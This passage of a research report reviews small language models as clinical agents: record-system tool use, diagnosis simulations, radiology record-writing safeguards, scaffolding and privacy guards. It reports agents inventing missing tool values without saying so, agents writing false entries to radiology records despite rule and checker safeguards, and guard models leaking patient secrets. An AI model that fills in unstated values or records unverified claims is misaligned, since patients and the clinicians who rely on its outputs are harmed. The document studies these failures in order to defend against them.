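How accurate a model needs to be depends on the consequences of missing a detail. Chuang and colleagues' version of Llama 3.1 found about 70% of the details in the dental notes, and about 95% of what it reported was correct. The 1,000 test notes contained 164 drug allergies. If the model found allergies at its average rate, it would miss about 49. A researcher estimating how common allergies are could correct for those misses, but a dentist relying on the model before prescribing penicillin would not know if it had missed a patient's allergy.

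## Can small models use clinical records and tools?

A 4B model can question a simulated patient, look up test results and diagnose common emergencies nearly as well as a model more than eighty times its size. It gets about half the cases wrong when tested on a wider range of diseases. Tests inside record systems have mostly used models far larger than nine billion parameters. Almost all the evidence comes from simulations.

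In the clinical text tasks in the previous section, the model was given the text to read. An agent has to find the right part of a patient's record itself, and may also write to it. A doctor can ignore a wrong answer on a screen, but a wrong entry in the record may mislead everyone who opens it later.

### What the agent has to do

Many hospital systems share data through a standard called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). It divides a record into small linked entries called resources, such as a description of the patient, a single blood result, or a prescription. Software fetches resources from the record server with a GET request and adds new ones with a POST request.

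Suppose a doctor asks an agent for the stroke risk of a 76-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat. A common score, CHA₂DS₂-VASc, gives 2 points for an age of 75 or more, 2 for an earlier stroke, and 1 each for being female, heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and diseased arteries. The agent has to:

1. choose a tool, such as one that searches the patient's diagnoses
2. fill in the tool's arguments, here the patient's number and the codes for the conditions
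3. follow links to other resources if the first result is incomplete
4. pass the values to a calculator
5. stop and ask the doctor if a value is missing

If the record lists high blood pressure and diabetes and rules out the other conditions, the score is 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. If the record doesn't mention strokes, the true score could be 7. An agent that assumes there were none returns a 5, and the doctor can't tell that it guessed.

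Calculators help a great deal with arithmetic. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* cites a study by Goodell and colleagues in which Llama-based agents got 88% of answers wrong without calculator tools and 16% wrong with them. The error rate of GPT-based agents fell from 64% to 4.8%. Some of the remaining errors probably occurred because the agents passed wrong values to a working calculator.

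Finding the values is harder. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) has 2,931 questions about patient records. The best agent tested, which could fetch data over several turns and run its own code, answered only 50.0% correctly. Agents needed code because FHIR resources nest values several levels deep and refer to one another. Agents that fetched more resources were more likely to have the right one, but the irrelevant ones made it harder to find. The open models in the test had 32 and 70 billion parameters, and newer models would probably do better.

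### Tests inside a record system

MedAgentBench, the best-known test of this kind, has 300 tasks on a live FHIR server. According to *GRASP* (2026), an agent has to query the server, reconcile medication orders and write new entries that match an expected result. It gets one attempt and, as *Medmarks* (2026) explains, fails if it needs more than eight rounds of requests. The first models tested completed between 4% and 70% of the tasks. Recent ones do much better:

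| Model | Parameters stored | MedAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 25.2B | 81.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 1 trillion | 84.7% |
| MedGemma 2 26B | 25.2B | 86.3% |
| Best proprietary model tested beside Cura 1T | not public | 93.7% |
| Cura 1T | about 1 trillion | 94.0% |

The Gemma scores come from Google and the others from *Cura 1T* (2026), which describes a healthcare model built on Kimi K2.6. The two teams may have used different software around the model, which can affect scores. *Medmarks* reports that adding a memory component raised GPT-4.1's success rate on this test from 91% to 98%. Every model in the table has at least 25 billion parameters, so the scores don't show how well a 4B or 9B model would do.

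Kimi K2.6 often chose the right clinical action but wrote an entry that the server rejected because a required field was missing or a code was wrong. Training on artificial examples of such entries, along with a correction to the test software, raised its score to 97.3%. The released model, which also had to keep its other skills, scored 94.0%. A small model will probably make the same kind of mistake. A hospital's server can detect these errors, but not a correctly formatted order for the wrong drug.

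Longer tasks are much harder. *CHI-Bench* (2026) tests administrative work such as getting an insurer's approval for a treatment. GPT-5.5 completed 20.9% of tasks on a single attempt and 9.3% on all three attempts. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 Mini completed 8.4% on a single attempt and none on all three. These tasks took more than 50 steps on average, which leaves far more room for mistakes than eight rounds do. *PhysicianBench* (2026), which allows up to 100 tool calls on a FHIR server, tests twelve models, none of them small.

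*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, warns that a model may do well on a static test but perform much worse once it has to call tools or keep track of a long record. Stanford Medicine's *clinical ai has boomed* (2026) describes studies in which accuracy fell when models had to ask follow-up questions or work with incomplete information.

### MedGemma 2

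Google released MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026. Mohta and Golden (2026), in *Introducing MedGemma 2*, present it as a base on which developers can build clinical tools for servers or offline devices. It comes in two sizes, both built on Gemma 4. Faisal (2026), in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*, gives the details:

| | MedGemma 2 E4B | MedGemma 2 26B |
|---|---|---|
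| Intended machine | Phones, tablets, laptops and offline clinic workstations | Hospital servers and private clouds |
| Size | 4 to 5 GB in a compressed build | 25.2B parameters stored, 3.8B active per token |
| Reported result | 82.3% on MedQA, against 69.1% for its predecessor | 86.3% on MedAgentBench, against 81.3% for Gemma 4 26B |

MedGemma 2 can write queries that pull a patient's history from a record system, write code that calculates clinical scores, and cite passages from PubMed or a hospital's own guidelines. For the previous generation, Google suggested using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a cloud model, to call tools. If the local agent can call them itself, the hospital has one less reason to send requests outside.

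The tool-use result is for the 26B version, which at 4 bits needs roughly the 14 GB of memory that Google lists for the Gemma 4 model of that size. It completed 15 more of the 300 tasks than Gemma 4, a small gain that could plausibly come from medical training. The E4B figure in Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026) comes from exam questions, so a clinic that wants to query records with this laptop version would need to test that use itself.

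Google has not published accuracy scores for the compressed E4B build either. The build is also slow for an agent. It produces 18.2 tokens a second on a Pixel 11 Pro, so an agent that writes 300 tokens in each of eight rounds would take about 132 seconds (2,400 ÷ 18.2) just to write its output.

Google tells developers that clinicians need to oversee and verify clinical tools built with MedGemma 2. The model's licence is also stricter than Gemma 4's. It has separate health terms and a list of prohibited uses, which a hospital's lawyers should read before anyone builds on the model.

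Some evidence suggests that a model of about this size can learn to use medical tools. *MIRA* (2026) describes an 8B model, MIRA-VL-8B, trained to use image tools. Averaged over nine sets of questions about medical images, it did about as well as larger open and specialised models. It mostly improved at perceiving and interpreting images, and hardly at all at recognising what they contain. The tests don't involve patient records.

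### An agent that chooses but never writes

A language model writes a tool call token by token, so it can write in a value that nobody gave it. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, remove that possibility by turning every decision into a multiple-choice question. The name comes from the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive judgement. Their agents use decision models, which read a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option without producing any text. A request goes through these steps:

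1. The decision model chooses from a list of every available tool plus "none of these".
2. If the top two tools are within 0.3 of each other in probability, a second question asks which one has arguments that fit the request.
3. Another question asks whether the chosen tool can do the job, and the agent declines if the probability is below 0.5.
4. Ordinary code turns each of the tool's arguments into a question. The options are values that the code found in the request, converted by fixed rules where necessary, or values that the tool's own description lists.
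5. If the request lacks a required value, the agent shows the user a fixed message asking for it.

Tzanis and Klontzas built six such agents on decision models of 4 to 35 billion parameters. They compared the agents with nine open language models, each run with reasoning on and off, on one 48 GB graphics card. The test had 1,952 requests for 157 imaging and biomedical research tools. Another 174 requests left out a value the tool needed.

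| | Six System 1 agents | Nine text-generating agents |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool, or rightly declined | 91.7% to 97.0% | 95.2% at best |
| Whole request correct | 81.4% to 93.9% | 91.3% at best |
| Calls with an invented value | None | 5.5% to 19.7% |
| Invented a missing required value | Never | Up to 62.1% of such requests |
| Seconds per request | 1.2 to 10.1 | 1.1 to 26.1 |

The best System 1 agent was a modest 2.6 points more accurate than the best text-generating agent, Qwen3.5-27B. Both used 27B models. The two weakest System 1 agents did worse than some of the language models, so the method doesn't guarantee a better agent.

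The difference in invented values matters more. If 5.5% of calls contain an invented value, an analysis that takes ten independent calls has a 43% chance (1 − 0.945¹⁰) of including at least one. At 19.7%, the chance would be 89%. Many of these values were settings that the user hadn't mentioned, such as file paths, and some may have been harmless. Those that change a calculation are dangerous because the analysis still runs.

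The test was somewhat harsh on the language models. They received only the request, whereas a hospital would normally tell its agent to ask about missing values. For the 174 incomplete requests, the scoring also required a tool call with the missing value left blank. A model that replied "Which scan do you mean?" would have failed, even though a doctor would welcome the question. The scores for correct behaviour on these requests, at most 5.7%, therefore understate how well the models did. But Qwen3.5-27B invented the missing value in 27.6% of them, which is an error under any scoring method.

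System 1 agents still make wrong choices, and each one filled the gap with some other value from the request in two to six of the incomplete requests. The code's handling of yes-or-no arguments could also be a problem in medicine, because it offers "not mentioned" only if the argument is optional. A stroke-risk calculator that required a yes or no about earlier strokes would apparently force the model to pick one, so the calculator should accept "unknown".

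The design can't write summaries, letters or explanations. It can use a value only if the request, the tool's description or an earlier result contains it, so it couldn't expand "blood thinners" into a list of drug names. The language models were better at filling in searches of databases full of identifiers, such as ClinicalTrials.gov. Tzanis and Klontzas didn't test the agents on patient records, and they scored only the first call for each request, without running any tools. A hospital could use this design to start a scan analysis, but it would need another model to read the notes.

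### Diagnosing with a 4B model and a 397B model

In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (September 2026), Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues tested agents that diagnose simulated patients. One model plays the patient, working from a real case. The agent asks it questions, uses tools to request examination findings, blood tests and radiology reports, and must submit one diagnosis within ten turns. On MIRA-v2, a set of 551 emergency cases covering seven common conditions, the best local model was right 90.0% of the time, compared with 90.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

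The local model was the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take 397 GB, so "on-premise" here means a server with several data-centre graphics cards. The agent also didn't connect to a record system through FHIR.

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation with Qwen3.5-4B in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*. They also used CDM, a set of acute abdominal pain cases, and VivaBench, which draws on published case reports from many specialties.

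| Model | Parameters | MIRA-v2 | CDM | VivaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.7B | 84.0% | 81.5% | 48.2% |
| Larger local model | 27B | not tested | not tested | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (cloud) | not given | not tested | not tested | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 397B | 90.0% | 83.8% | 72.2% |

Only the first three rows are directly comparable, because the last row comes from Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, who used more CDM and VivaBench cases and different scoring. The 4B model is a few points behind on common emergencies but trails a 27B model by almost 19 points on VivaBench.

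One VivaBench patient had tuberculosis of the nervous system. In three of five runs, the 4B agent ordered the right test and received a positive result for tuberculosis, but diagnosed something else. In the other two runs, it never ordered the test and diagnosed a stroke. A better tool would not have helped in the first three runs, because the agent already had the positive result.

### Knowing when to hand over to a doctor

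Qiu and colleagues also looked for a cheap way to tell which diagnoses a doctor should check. When the agent is ready to submit, software hides its diagnosis and reasoning and shows the same 4B model only the evidence collected. The model rates on a five-level scale whether that evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis. The software reads the probability of each level and calculates

score = 0 × p₁ + 0.25 × p₂ + 0.5 × p₃ + 0.75 × p₄ + 1 × p₅

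If the probabilities are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, the score is 0.79. Before calculating the score, the software corrects the probabilities for the model's tendency to favour certain levels even without any evidence. This correction requires one extra pass through the model, which takes less than 0.3% of a consultation's time.

On MIRA-v2, the half of the cases with the highest scores contained only three wrong diagnoses, an accuracy of 98.9%. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues got the same accuracy on about half the cases with a larger model. They ran each consultation five times and accepted diagnoses that stayed the same, which takes about five times the computation.

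Before using the method, a hospital would test it on a few hundred of its own cases. The software accepts the top half, and Qiu and colleagues let the hospital continue only if the Wilson bound, the lower end of a statistical range for accuracy on those accepted cases, is above 95%. With 150 accepted cases, that means at most three errors.

On VivaBench, the top half was only 55.5% correct, and the procedure sent every case to a doctor in all 200 simulated trials, even with the threshold lowered to 90%. This is appropriate when a model can't do the task, but it saves no work.

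The method also did worse when information was missing. On 181 liver cancer records from the researchers' own hospital, accuracy in the top half fell from 98.9% to 84.6% when they removed the imaging reports. Even with the reports, the model did no better than a simple search for cancer terms. Running the agent five times didn't help with the incomplete records, because it often repeated the same mistake.

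### False entries in radiology records

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write to clinical records. The researchers, at the Charité hospital in Berlin, built 48 artificial cases in which an agent had to document that someone had communicated a finding, prepare a cancer conference or update a follow-up. For 43 of these cases, they made a second version with a misleading document added, such as a transfer letter that puts a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

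Six agents worked through the cases. Two ran locally at 4 bits, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, which take about 15.5 GB and 13.5 GB for their parameters. The others were Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and two open models with 428 and about 744 billion parameters. The researchers ran every case under three levels of protection, 1,638 runs in all, and counted those in which the agent recorded something that could immediately affect a patient's care:

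| Protection before each entry | Runs with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary access permissions | 19.4% |
| Permissions and 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, rules and a local 31B model as checker | 13.2% |

With permissions alone, the rate ranged from 7.3% to 27.1% depending on the agent. The rules check, for example, that a cited report exists and belongs to the right examination. In one run, a new scan showed a blood clot in the lung that nobody had reported to the ward. The agent tried to record a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) from the previous day's X-ray as a finding already communicated. A rule blocked the entry, and the agent removed the statement and asked for someone to report the clot.

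The agents' errors came mostly from misjudging what they had read. They opened the misleading document in 83% of runs, whether or not they later made an error, and 58% of the false statements cited it. About two-thirds of the entries that the safeguards blocked would have caused no violation, so the agents had to revise correct work. The study didn't include a model under 27 billion parameters. Since even these much larger agents made serious errors, a person should approve each entry before a 4-billion-parameter agent writes it to a record.

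### Evidence from real clinics

Ardic (2026) reviewed clinical agents in November and found mostly technical tests and prototypes, with few prospective studies in routine care. Prospective studies follow patients from the start. The diagnostic tests above replay old cases that already include every result the agent might request. In routine care, an agent would have to wait for results and might ask for a test that nobody has performed.

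MIRA, the most prominent recent agent, has the same limitation. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, published in Nature in 2026, describes this record-based agent, after which the MIRA-v2 cases are named. The researchers evaluated it in a closed copy of a record system, so its safety with real patients is still unknown, as EMJ's *EHR-integrated AI agent boosts clinical decisions* points out. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues also call for prospective studies. They found lower accuracy for older patients, so an agent might send these patients to a doctor more often or misdiagnose them.

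Small medical models are already reaching patients in narrower roles. Faisal reports that Jacaranda Health adapted an earlier MedGemma for a text-message service for mothers in Tanzania, and that the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi is adapting it for outpatient triage and skin screening. Neither report includes measured effects on patients, and neither project involves an agent that works through hospital records. A hospital could begin gathering evidence by running a small agent silently alongside its doctors, with read-only access, and comparing its answers with theirs before anyone acts on the agent's.

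## Can better scaffolding or a larger helper close the gap?

Better scaffolding makes small models much better at looking up facts and using tools, but it also helps larger models, so the gap often stays about the same. A larger model in the cloud can close more of the gap, but it usually needs some patient information. Report writing has improved mainly when a larger model writes the report or the small model gets special training.

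### The case for small models by default

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a paper by NVIDIA researchers, argues that today's agents rely too much on large models. Most of an agent's steps are narrow and repetitive, such as working out what a user wants, filling in a template or writing a tool call. The paper proposes giving these steps to small models trained for them and calling a large model only for open conversation or hard reasoning.

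The researchers argue that long instructions already limit a general model to a few of its skills, so a small model trained on those skills should be enough. The software around an agent also needs every tool call in exactly the right format, and a model trained on one format is less likely to slip into another. For training data, they suggest logging the agent's calls until there are 10,000 to 100,000 examples, removing sensitive data, grouping similar requests and training a small model on each group. In a hospital, those logs would be full of patient data, so they would need the same protection as patient records.

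The researchers examined three open-source agents and estimated that small models could handle 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates computer programs through the screen. They did not test these estimates by replacing the models.

The most common objection is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task. The researchers reply that studies of size and performance usually keep the model's design fixed, but developers can now choose designs that suit small models. They add that a small model can be trained for the task or given more time to reason, and that agents break hard problems into steps too simple to need deep understanding.

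That last reply is the hardest to accept in medicine, because some model has to break the problem up, and the difficult step may be the last one. The 4B agent had finished the simple steps and had a positive tuberculosis result, but it still diagnosed something else.

The researchers concede more on two other objections. Running costs may favour large providers, and the industry's head start with large models may continue.

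### One agent or a team?

Wang and Brorsson (2026), in *Rethinking Scale*, tested whether tools and teamwork make up for small size. They used 27 open models, nearly all under 10B, on 20 sets of financial tasks, with 50 examples from each. Each model worked in three ways:

- alone, answering directly
- as a single agent with a calculator, Wikipedia and web search
- as a team, in which a supervisor passes each task to one of three specialists

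| | Model alone | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gain over the model alone | 0 | 4.85 | 0.36 |
| Tasks that ended in a valid response | 99.7% | 79.9% | 72.0% |
| Seconds per task | 12.4 | 23.3 | 22.8 |
| Tokens per task | 2,356 | 8,040 | 14,618 |

The quality figure combines many different measures, so it is useful only for comparing the three set-ups. Wang and Brorsson conclude that the single agent offers the best balance of performance and cost. They also report that the team used 71% less energy per token than the model alone. But the team used six times as many tokens, so by these figures it needed about 1.8 times as much energy per task as the model alone. The single agent needed about 1.9 times as much.

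The single agent failed to return a valid response to one task in five, often because its history no longer fit in the context window. In the team, the supervisor sometimes delegated a task badly or not at all. These failures are easy to detect, and Wang and Brorsson advise falling back on the model alone when they happen.

The best set-up also depended on the task. Models working alone were competitive at labelling tasks, such as finding names in a text, so a hospital that wants to extract medications from notes may not need an agent. The single agent did better at answering questions and writing summaries. The team did best at predicting bankruptcies, though often by a small margin. Many of the models were a generation or more behind current ones, and the agents had at most five turns, so newer models would probably fail less often.

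### Shorter prompts and a difficulty score

Most scaffolds have long prompts written for large models. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, built one for small models instead. Its prompt optimizer uses fixed rules, without another model:

1. It replaces wordy phrases with short ones.
2. It splits sentences of more than 20 words.
3. It deletes repeated sentences and polite phrases.
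4. It turns the instructions into bullet points.
5. It cuts whatever still exceeds a limit, such as 1,024 tokens for a model of 1B to 3B.

"Please make sure to check the allergy list in order to see whether the patient can take penicillin" would become "Check the allergy list to see whether the patient can take penicillin". The last rule needs care in a hospital, because it could remove a privacy instruction at the end of a long prompt.

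EffGen also scores each request for difficulty before starting work. Five factors each get up to 10 points:

difficulty = 0.15 × length + 0.25 × number of requirements + 0.20 × subject areas + 0.20 × tools needed + 0.20 × depth of reasoning

Suppose a request to compare two blood thinners scores 4, 6, 5, 5 and 7. The weighted total is 0.6 + 1.5 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.4 = 5.5. If the total is below 7, as here, a single agent does the work. At 7 or above, the software splits the task among several agents that all use the same local model, so this kind of routing never brings in a larger one.

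The score depends on the wording, mostly on counts and keywords. "Can she stay on vemurafenib?" would score about 2, although it is one of the hardest questions in this report to answer.

Srivastava and colleagues tested EffGen on 13 benchmarks with Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models. They then removed one part at a time and measured how many percentage points the average score lost:

| Part removed | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
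|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimization | 11.2 | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Routing by difficulty | 3.6 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Splitting tasks | 3.3 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Memory | 1.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| All four | 13.2 | 12.3 | 12.7 |

Prompt optimization matters most for the smallest model, which has the most trouble with long instructions, while routing matters most for the largest. Together, EffGen's four parts help models of every size by about the same amount. With EffGen, the 1.5B model scored 47.4% and the 32B model 71.0%, a gap of 23.5 points, compared with 24.0 without it. The 7B model with EffGen beat the 32B model without it, by 63.1% to 58.3%, but anyone able to run the 32B model could use EffGen too.

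Looking up facts is an exception. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the 7B model scored 14% with only a search tool and 76% with EffGen. The 32B model went from 38% to 84%, so the gap between them shrank from 24 points to 8. The 1.5B model rose from 8% to 40% and fell further behind both. Every SimpleQA score is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that the test had only 50 questions.

EffGen did not make these models good research agents. The 7B model scored 22% on GAIA, apparently on just 32 questions, while the 4B agents with research training scored 64% to 95% on the text-only set. The question sets differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training matters more than scaffolding on this kind of task.

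Search can even make a small model less accurate. On a set of school science questions, the 1.5B model answered 67% correctly by itself but only 59% and 54% with two popular scaffolds, because it gave up correct answers after reading the retrieved text. EffGen, which filters that text, raised the score to 78%. A clinic that connects a very small model to a search tool should check that the tool improves the model's answers.

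### A cloud model that only helps with the set-up

*OpenJarvis* uses a large model to adjust the scaffold but not to do the daily work. When its developers first replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B in two existing personal assistants and changed nothing else, accuracy fell by 25 to 39 points. Automatically tuning the prompts recovered only about 5 points, because the tool descriptions, memory and other settings still suited the cloud model.

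They then let a cloud model work on the whole set-up. It reads logs of the local agent's work and groups the failures by cause, such as never opening the calendar when a question depends on it. It proposes changes to the prompts, tools, settings or even the local model's parameters. The software tests each change on separate examples and keeps it only if the targeted failures become rarer and nothing else gets much worse. This recovered 13 to 32 points. The tuned local set-ups came within an average of 3.2 points of the best cloud model across eight benchmarks, though that average isn't specific to the 9B model.

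After tuning, the agent runs entirely on the user's machine. But tuning it on a hospital's real logs would expose to the cloud model what doctors asked and what the records contained. The hospital could instead tune the agent on artificial patients, then test it locally on real cases.

Even so, two of the project's researchers write in *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon and Narayan, 2026) that local models still trail the best cloud models, especially on complex reasoning and research-heavy work.

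### A local reader and a cloud planner

Other designs use the cloud model for every question but keep the documents local. In *Minions*, a Stanford project, the cloud model plans the work and the local model does the reading. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient has ever bled while taking warfarin, and the record is 300 pages long. The fuller version of the method, called MinionS, works like this:

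1. The cloud model receives the question, but not the record, and writes a short program.
2. The hospital's computer runs the program, which cuts the record into pieces and attaches a simple instruction to each, such as "List any bleeding with its date".
3. The local model answers for each piece, with an explanation and a citation, or abstains if it finds nothing relevant.
4. The software discards the abstentions and sends the other answers to the cloud model.
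5. The cloud model writes the final answer or starts another round.

*Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a simpler version in which the two models just chat. The table gives accuracy on LongHealth, a set of questions about artificial patient records. GPT-4o, the cloud model, scored 74.8% when it read the full records itself.

| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
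| Local model alone | 34.5% | 46.8% |
| Chat with the cloud model | 48.2% | 63.5% |
| Cloud model splits up the task | 70.3% | 74.0% |

Splitting up the task works because small models struggle with multi-part instructions and long texts. In separate tests, the 3B model did 56 points better when it received the parts of an instruction one at a time, and its accuracy on a simple task fell by 13% as the text grew from under 1,000 tokens to over 65,000. All these models are from 2024, so the gain from splitting tasks could be quite different with current ones.

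Narayan and colleagues aimed to save money and state that they did not address privacy. In the warfarin example, the cloud company would receive the question, perhaps with the patient's name in it, and every bleeding episode the local model found. The rest of the record would stay in the hospital unless the local model included some of it in an explanation. The hospital would also be running a program that an outside model wrote, so the program should have no network access.

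Saad-Falcon and Narayan describe a version called Secure Minions that runs the cloud model inside confidential computing hardware, which has the limits described earlier.

### Summaries can identify a patient

In a simpler design, the local model writes one summary and the cloud model answers from it. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) calls the local model the compressor and the cloud model the predictor. On LongHealth, answers were up to 3.1 times as accurate with compressors of 7 to 8 billion parameters as with compressors of 1 to 1.5 billion. With the larger compressors, accuracy was also 4 points higher than when GPT-4o read the full record. Enlarging the compressor from about 1B to 7B improved accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the predictor from 70B to 405B improved it by only 12%. A hospital using this design would therefore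 probably gain more from improving the local model than the cloud model.

He and colleagues also measured how much of a record each summary preserves, using an estimate of mutual information:

information = average of [log P(summary given its own record) − log (average P(summary given each record in the set))]

The result is 0 if a summary would fit any of 20 patients equally well, and log 20, or about 3.0, if it could only have come from one of them. Summaries by the largest Qwen and Gemma compressors came close to the maximum.

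This is bad for privacy. A summary scores well on this measure when it points to one particular record, so anyone who holds a copy of the records can easily match a high-scoring summary to its patient. He and colleagues also didn't ask the compressors to remove names, and one summary they print begins with the (fictional) patient's name and date of birth.

Summaries also lose details that the cloud model can't recover. In that example, the question was where a patient's skin cancer had spread. The summary named the brain and lymph nodes but reduced the rest to "multiple metastases", so the answer left out the lungs, liver, heart, muscles and bone. About 30% of the compressors' errors were omissions like this one. In another 36%, the summary contained a wrong answer, and in the remaining third it contained no answer.

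### Replacing private details with placeholders

*A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025) describes two ways a local model can protect data. As a gatekeeper, it filters or disguises the text before sending it to a cloud model. As a guardian, it keeps the private context local and adds it to the cloud model's answer.

*PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gatekeeper for agents that hides private values from the cloud model. In the paper's example, the question is how much money Alice will have left after paying her rent. The local model marks the private values, and ordinary software replaces them with labels such as BALANCE and RENT. The cloud model plans the step "subtract RENT from BALANCE", and the software on the user's device puts the real numbers back and does the calculation. In tests on three sets of agent tasks, this system was 15% to 36%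 more accurate than earlier designs that pair a local and a cloud model, and it leaked two to six times less private information.

The labels suit medical calculations, such as a drug dose based on weight and kidney function, much better than medical judgement, where the answer often depends on the private details. If the software replaces "vemurafenib" and "pregnant" with DRUG and CONDITION, the cloud model can't determine whether the drug is safe. Changing the values instead of hiding them can produce wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues found that a cloud model given false amounts used them in its calculation, and a false kidney result could lead to a wrong dose in the same way.

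The labels reveal some information even when they work perfectly. Yuan and colleagues count the types of the hidden values as information the cloud model needs, so labels such as BALANCE and RENT still show that the question is about money. *Ask Without Telling* (2026) criticizes such methods in general because they hide the details but preserve the meaning of the task. If the agent uses an outside tool, such as a web search, that tool receives the real values.

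### When the guard misses something

Suppose a discharge letter mentions "Anna Keller" ten times and once calls her "the mayor's wife", and the local model detects only the name. PAAC's software keeps a list of everything it has replaced, so it hides the name every time. The description isn't on the list, so it goes to the cloud unchanged and can't be taken back. It stays in the cloud model's history for the rest of the task, and the cloud company now holds health information about someone many people in the town could name.

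Langiu (2026), in *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony*, measured how often a local guard model misses secrets in prompts. The guard shortens and rewrites each prompt, splits it into smaller tasks and sends the riskiest tasks to a trusted or in-house model. The artificial test prompts contained planted secrets, both personal ones, such as insurance numbers and medical data, and institutional ones, such as system passwords. Half the prompt types were short and tidy, and the others were long pasted documents.

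| Guard model | Prompts | Secrets that got through |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,000 prompts of all types | 420 of 3,250 (12.9%) |
| 7B | Only long documents with institutional secrets | 420 of 1,250 (33.6%) |
| 30B | 50 of the most complex long documents | 117 of 215 (54.4%) |
| 70B | 50 long documents | 3 of 250 (1.2%) |

The 7B model caught every personal secret in this test, but in an earlier run with 40 prompts, a 7B model let at least one secret through every time. The prompted models in Lausanne also found few of the names and dates in real records, so the result on artificial prompts is a poor guide to performance on discharge letters.

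A low miss rate can still expose many patients, because a letter contains many identifying details. If a letter has 20 and the guard misses each one independently 1.2% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.988²⁰, or about 21%. At a miss rate of 12.9%, the chance is about 94%.

In the experiments, the 7B model cut cloud costs by 45% but still let secrets through. This suggests that shortening a prompt is not the same as removing its secrets, although Langiu argues that the two are in effect one operation. Langiu's advice to run a filter with fixed rules first, and then let the language model shorten the text, is sounder. Fixed rules work well for insurance and phone numbers, but for names and descriptions a hospital would also need a labelling model trained on its own notes. The claim that a fixed filter and an 8B model together would leak nothing is a projection,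 not a test result.

A hospital that uses a guard would therefore still need a contract covering patient data with the cloud company. With that contract in place, the guard is useful for reducing how much of that data the hospital sends.

The guardian design avoids most of this risk. The doctor's software could ask the cloud model a general question, such as how apixaban and warfarin compare in dialysis patients, and let the local model apply the answer to the patient's record. The cloud company would learn the topic but receive nothing from the chart. But applying general evidence to a particular patient is one of the things small models do worst.

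### Has any of this improved reports?

Scaffolding and larger helpers have closed some of the gap, but the evidence doesn't yet show that scaffolding alone can make an untrained small model a good report writer. He et al. tested a design on 20 English tasks from DeepResearch Bench in which a predictor model planned eight searches per task, local compressor models summarised the pages, and the predictor wrote the report. With GPT-4o as the predictor, compressors as small as 3B reached 99% of the quality of the best cloud set-up for 26% of the cloud fees. Reports made with a 14B compressor scored 2.3% higher than those GPT-4o wrote after reading the pages itself, a small difference on 20 tasks.

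A small model can therefore do much of the reading for a report. But when He and colleagues tried Llama models with 8B, 70B and 405B parameters as the writer, the larger ones consistently scored higher.

*ScaffoldAgent* (2026) tests scaffolding more directly by running the same model with several scaffolds. With the paper's own scaffold, which keeps revising the outline during the research, Qwen3-32B scored 44.7 on DeepResearch Bench, 2.2 points above its score with the next best scaffold. Citation accuracy improved much more, reaching 54%, compared with 40% for the next best scaffold and 24% for a basic search loop. But a 32B model is well above the small range, and DR Tulu, an 8B model, reached about the same report score through training.

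*AgentCPM-Report* (2026) uses an 8B model that alternates between drafting and looking for places to go deeper, so it doesn't need a perfect outline at the start. Small models need to learn to work this way, so its developers trained the model in three stages, first on separate skills and then on the whole writing process. Because the paper combines the scaffold with this training, its results can't show what the scaffold would do for a model without the training.

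A hospital that needs a report on a general topic, such as blood thinners in dialysis, could have a local model read public pages and a cloud model write the report. The cloud company would receive the question and the local model's summaries, but no patient data. There is little privacy to protect here, and the main benefit of the local model is lower cost.
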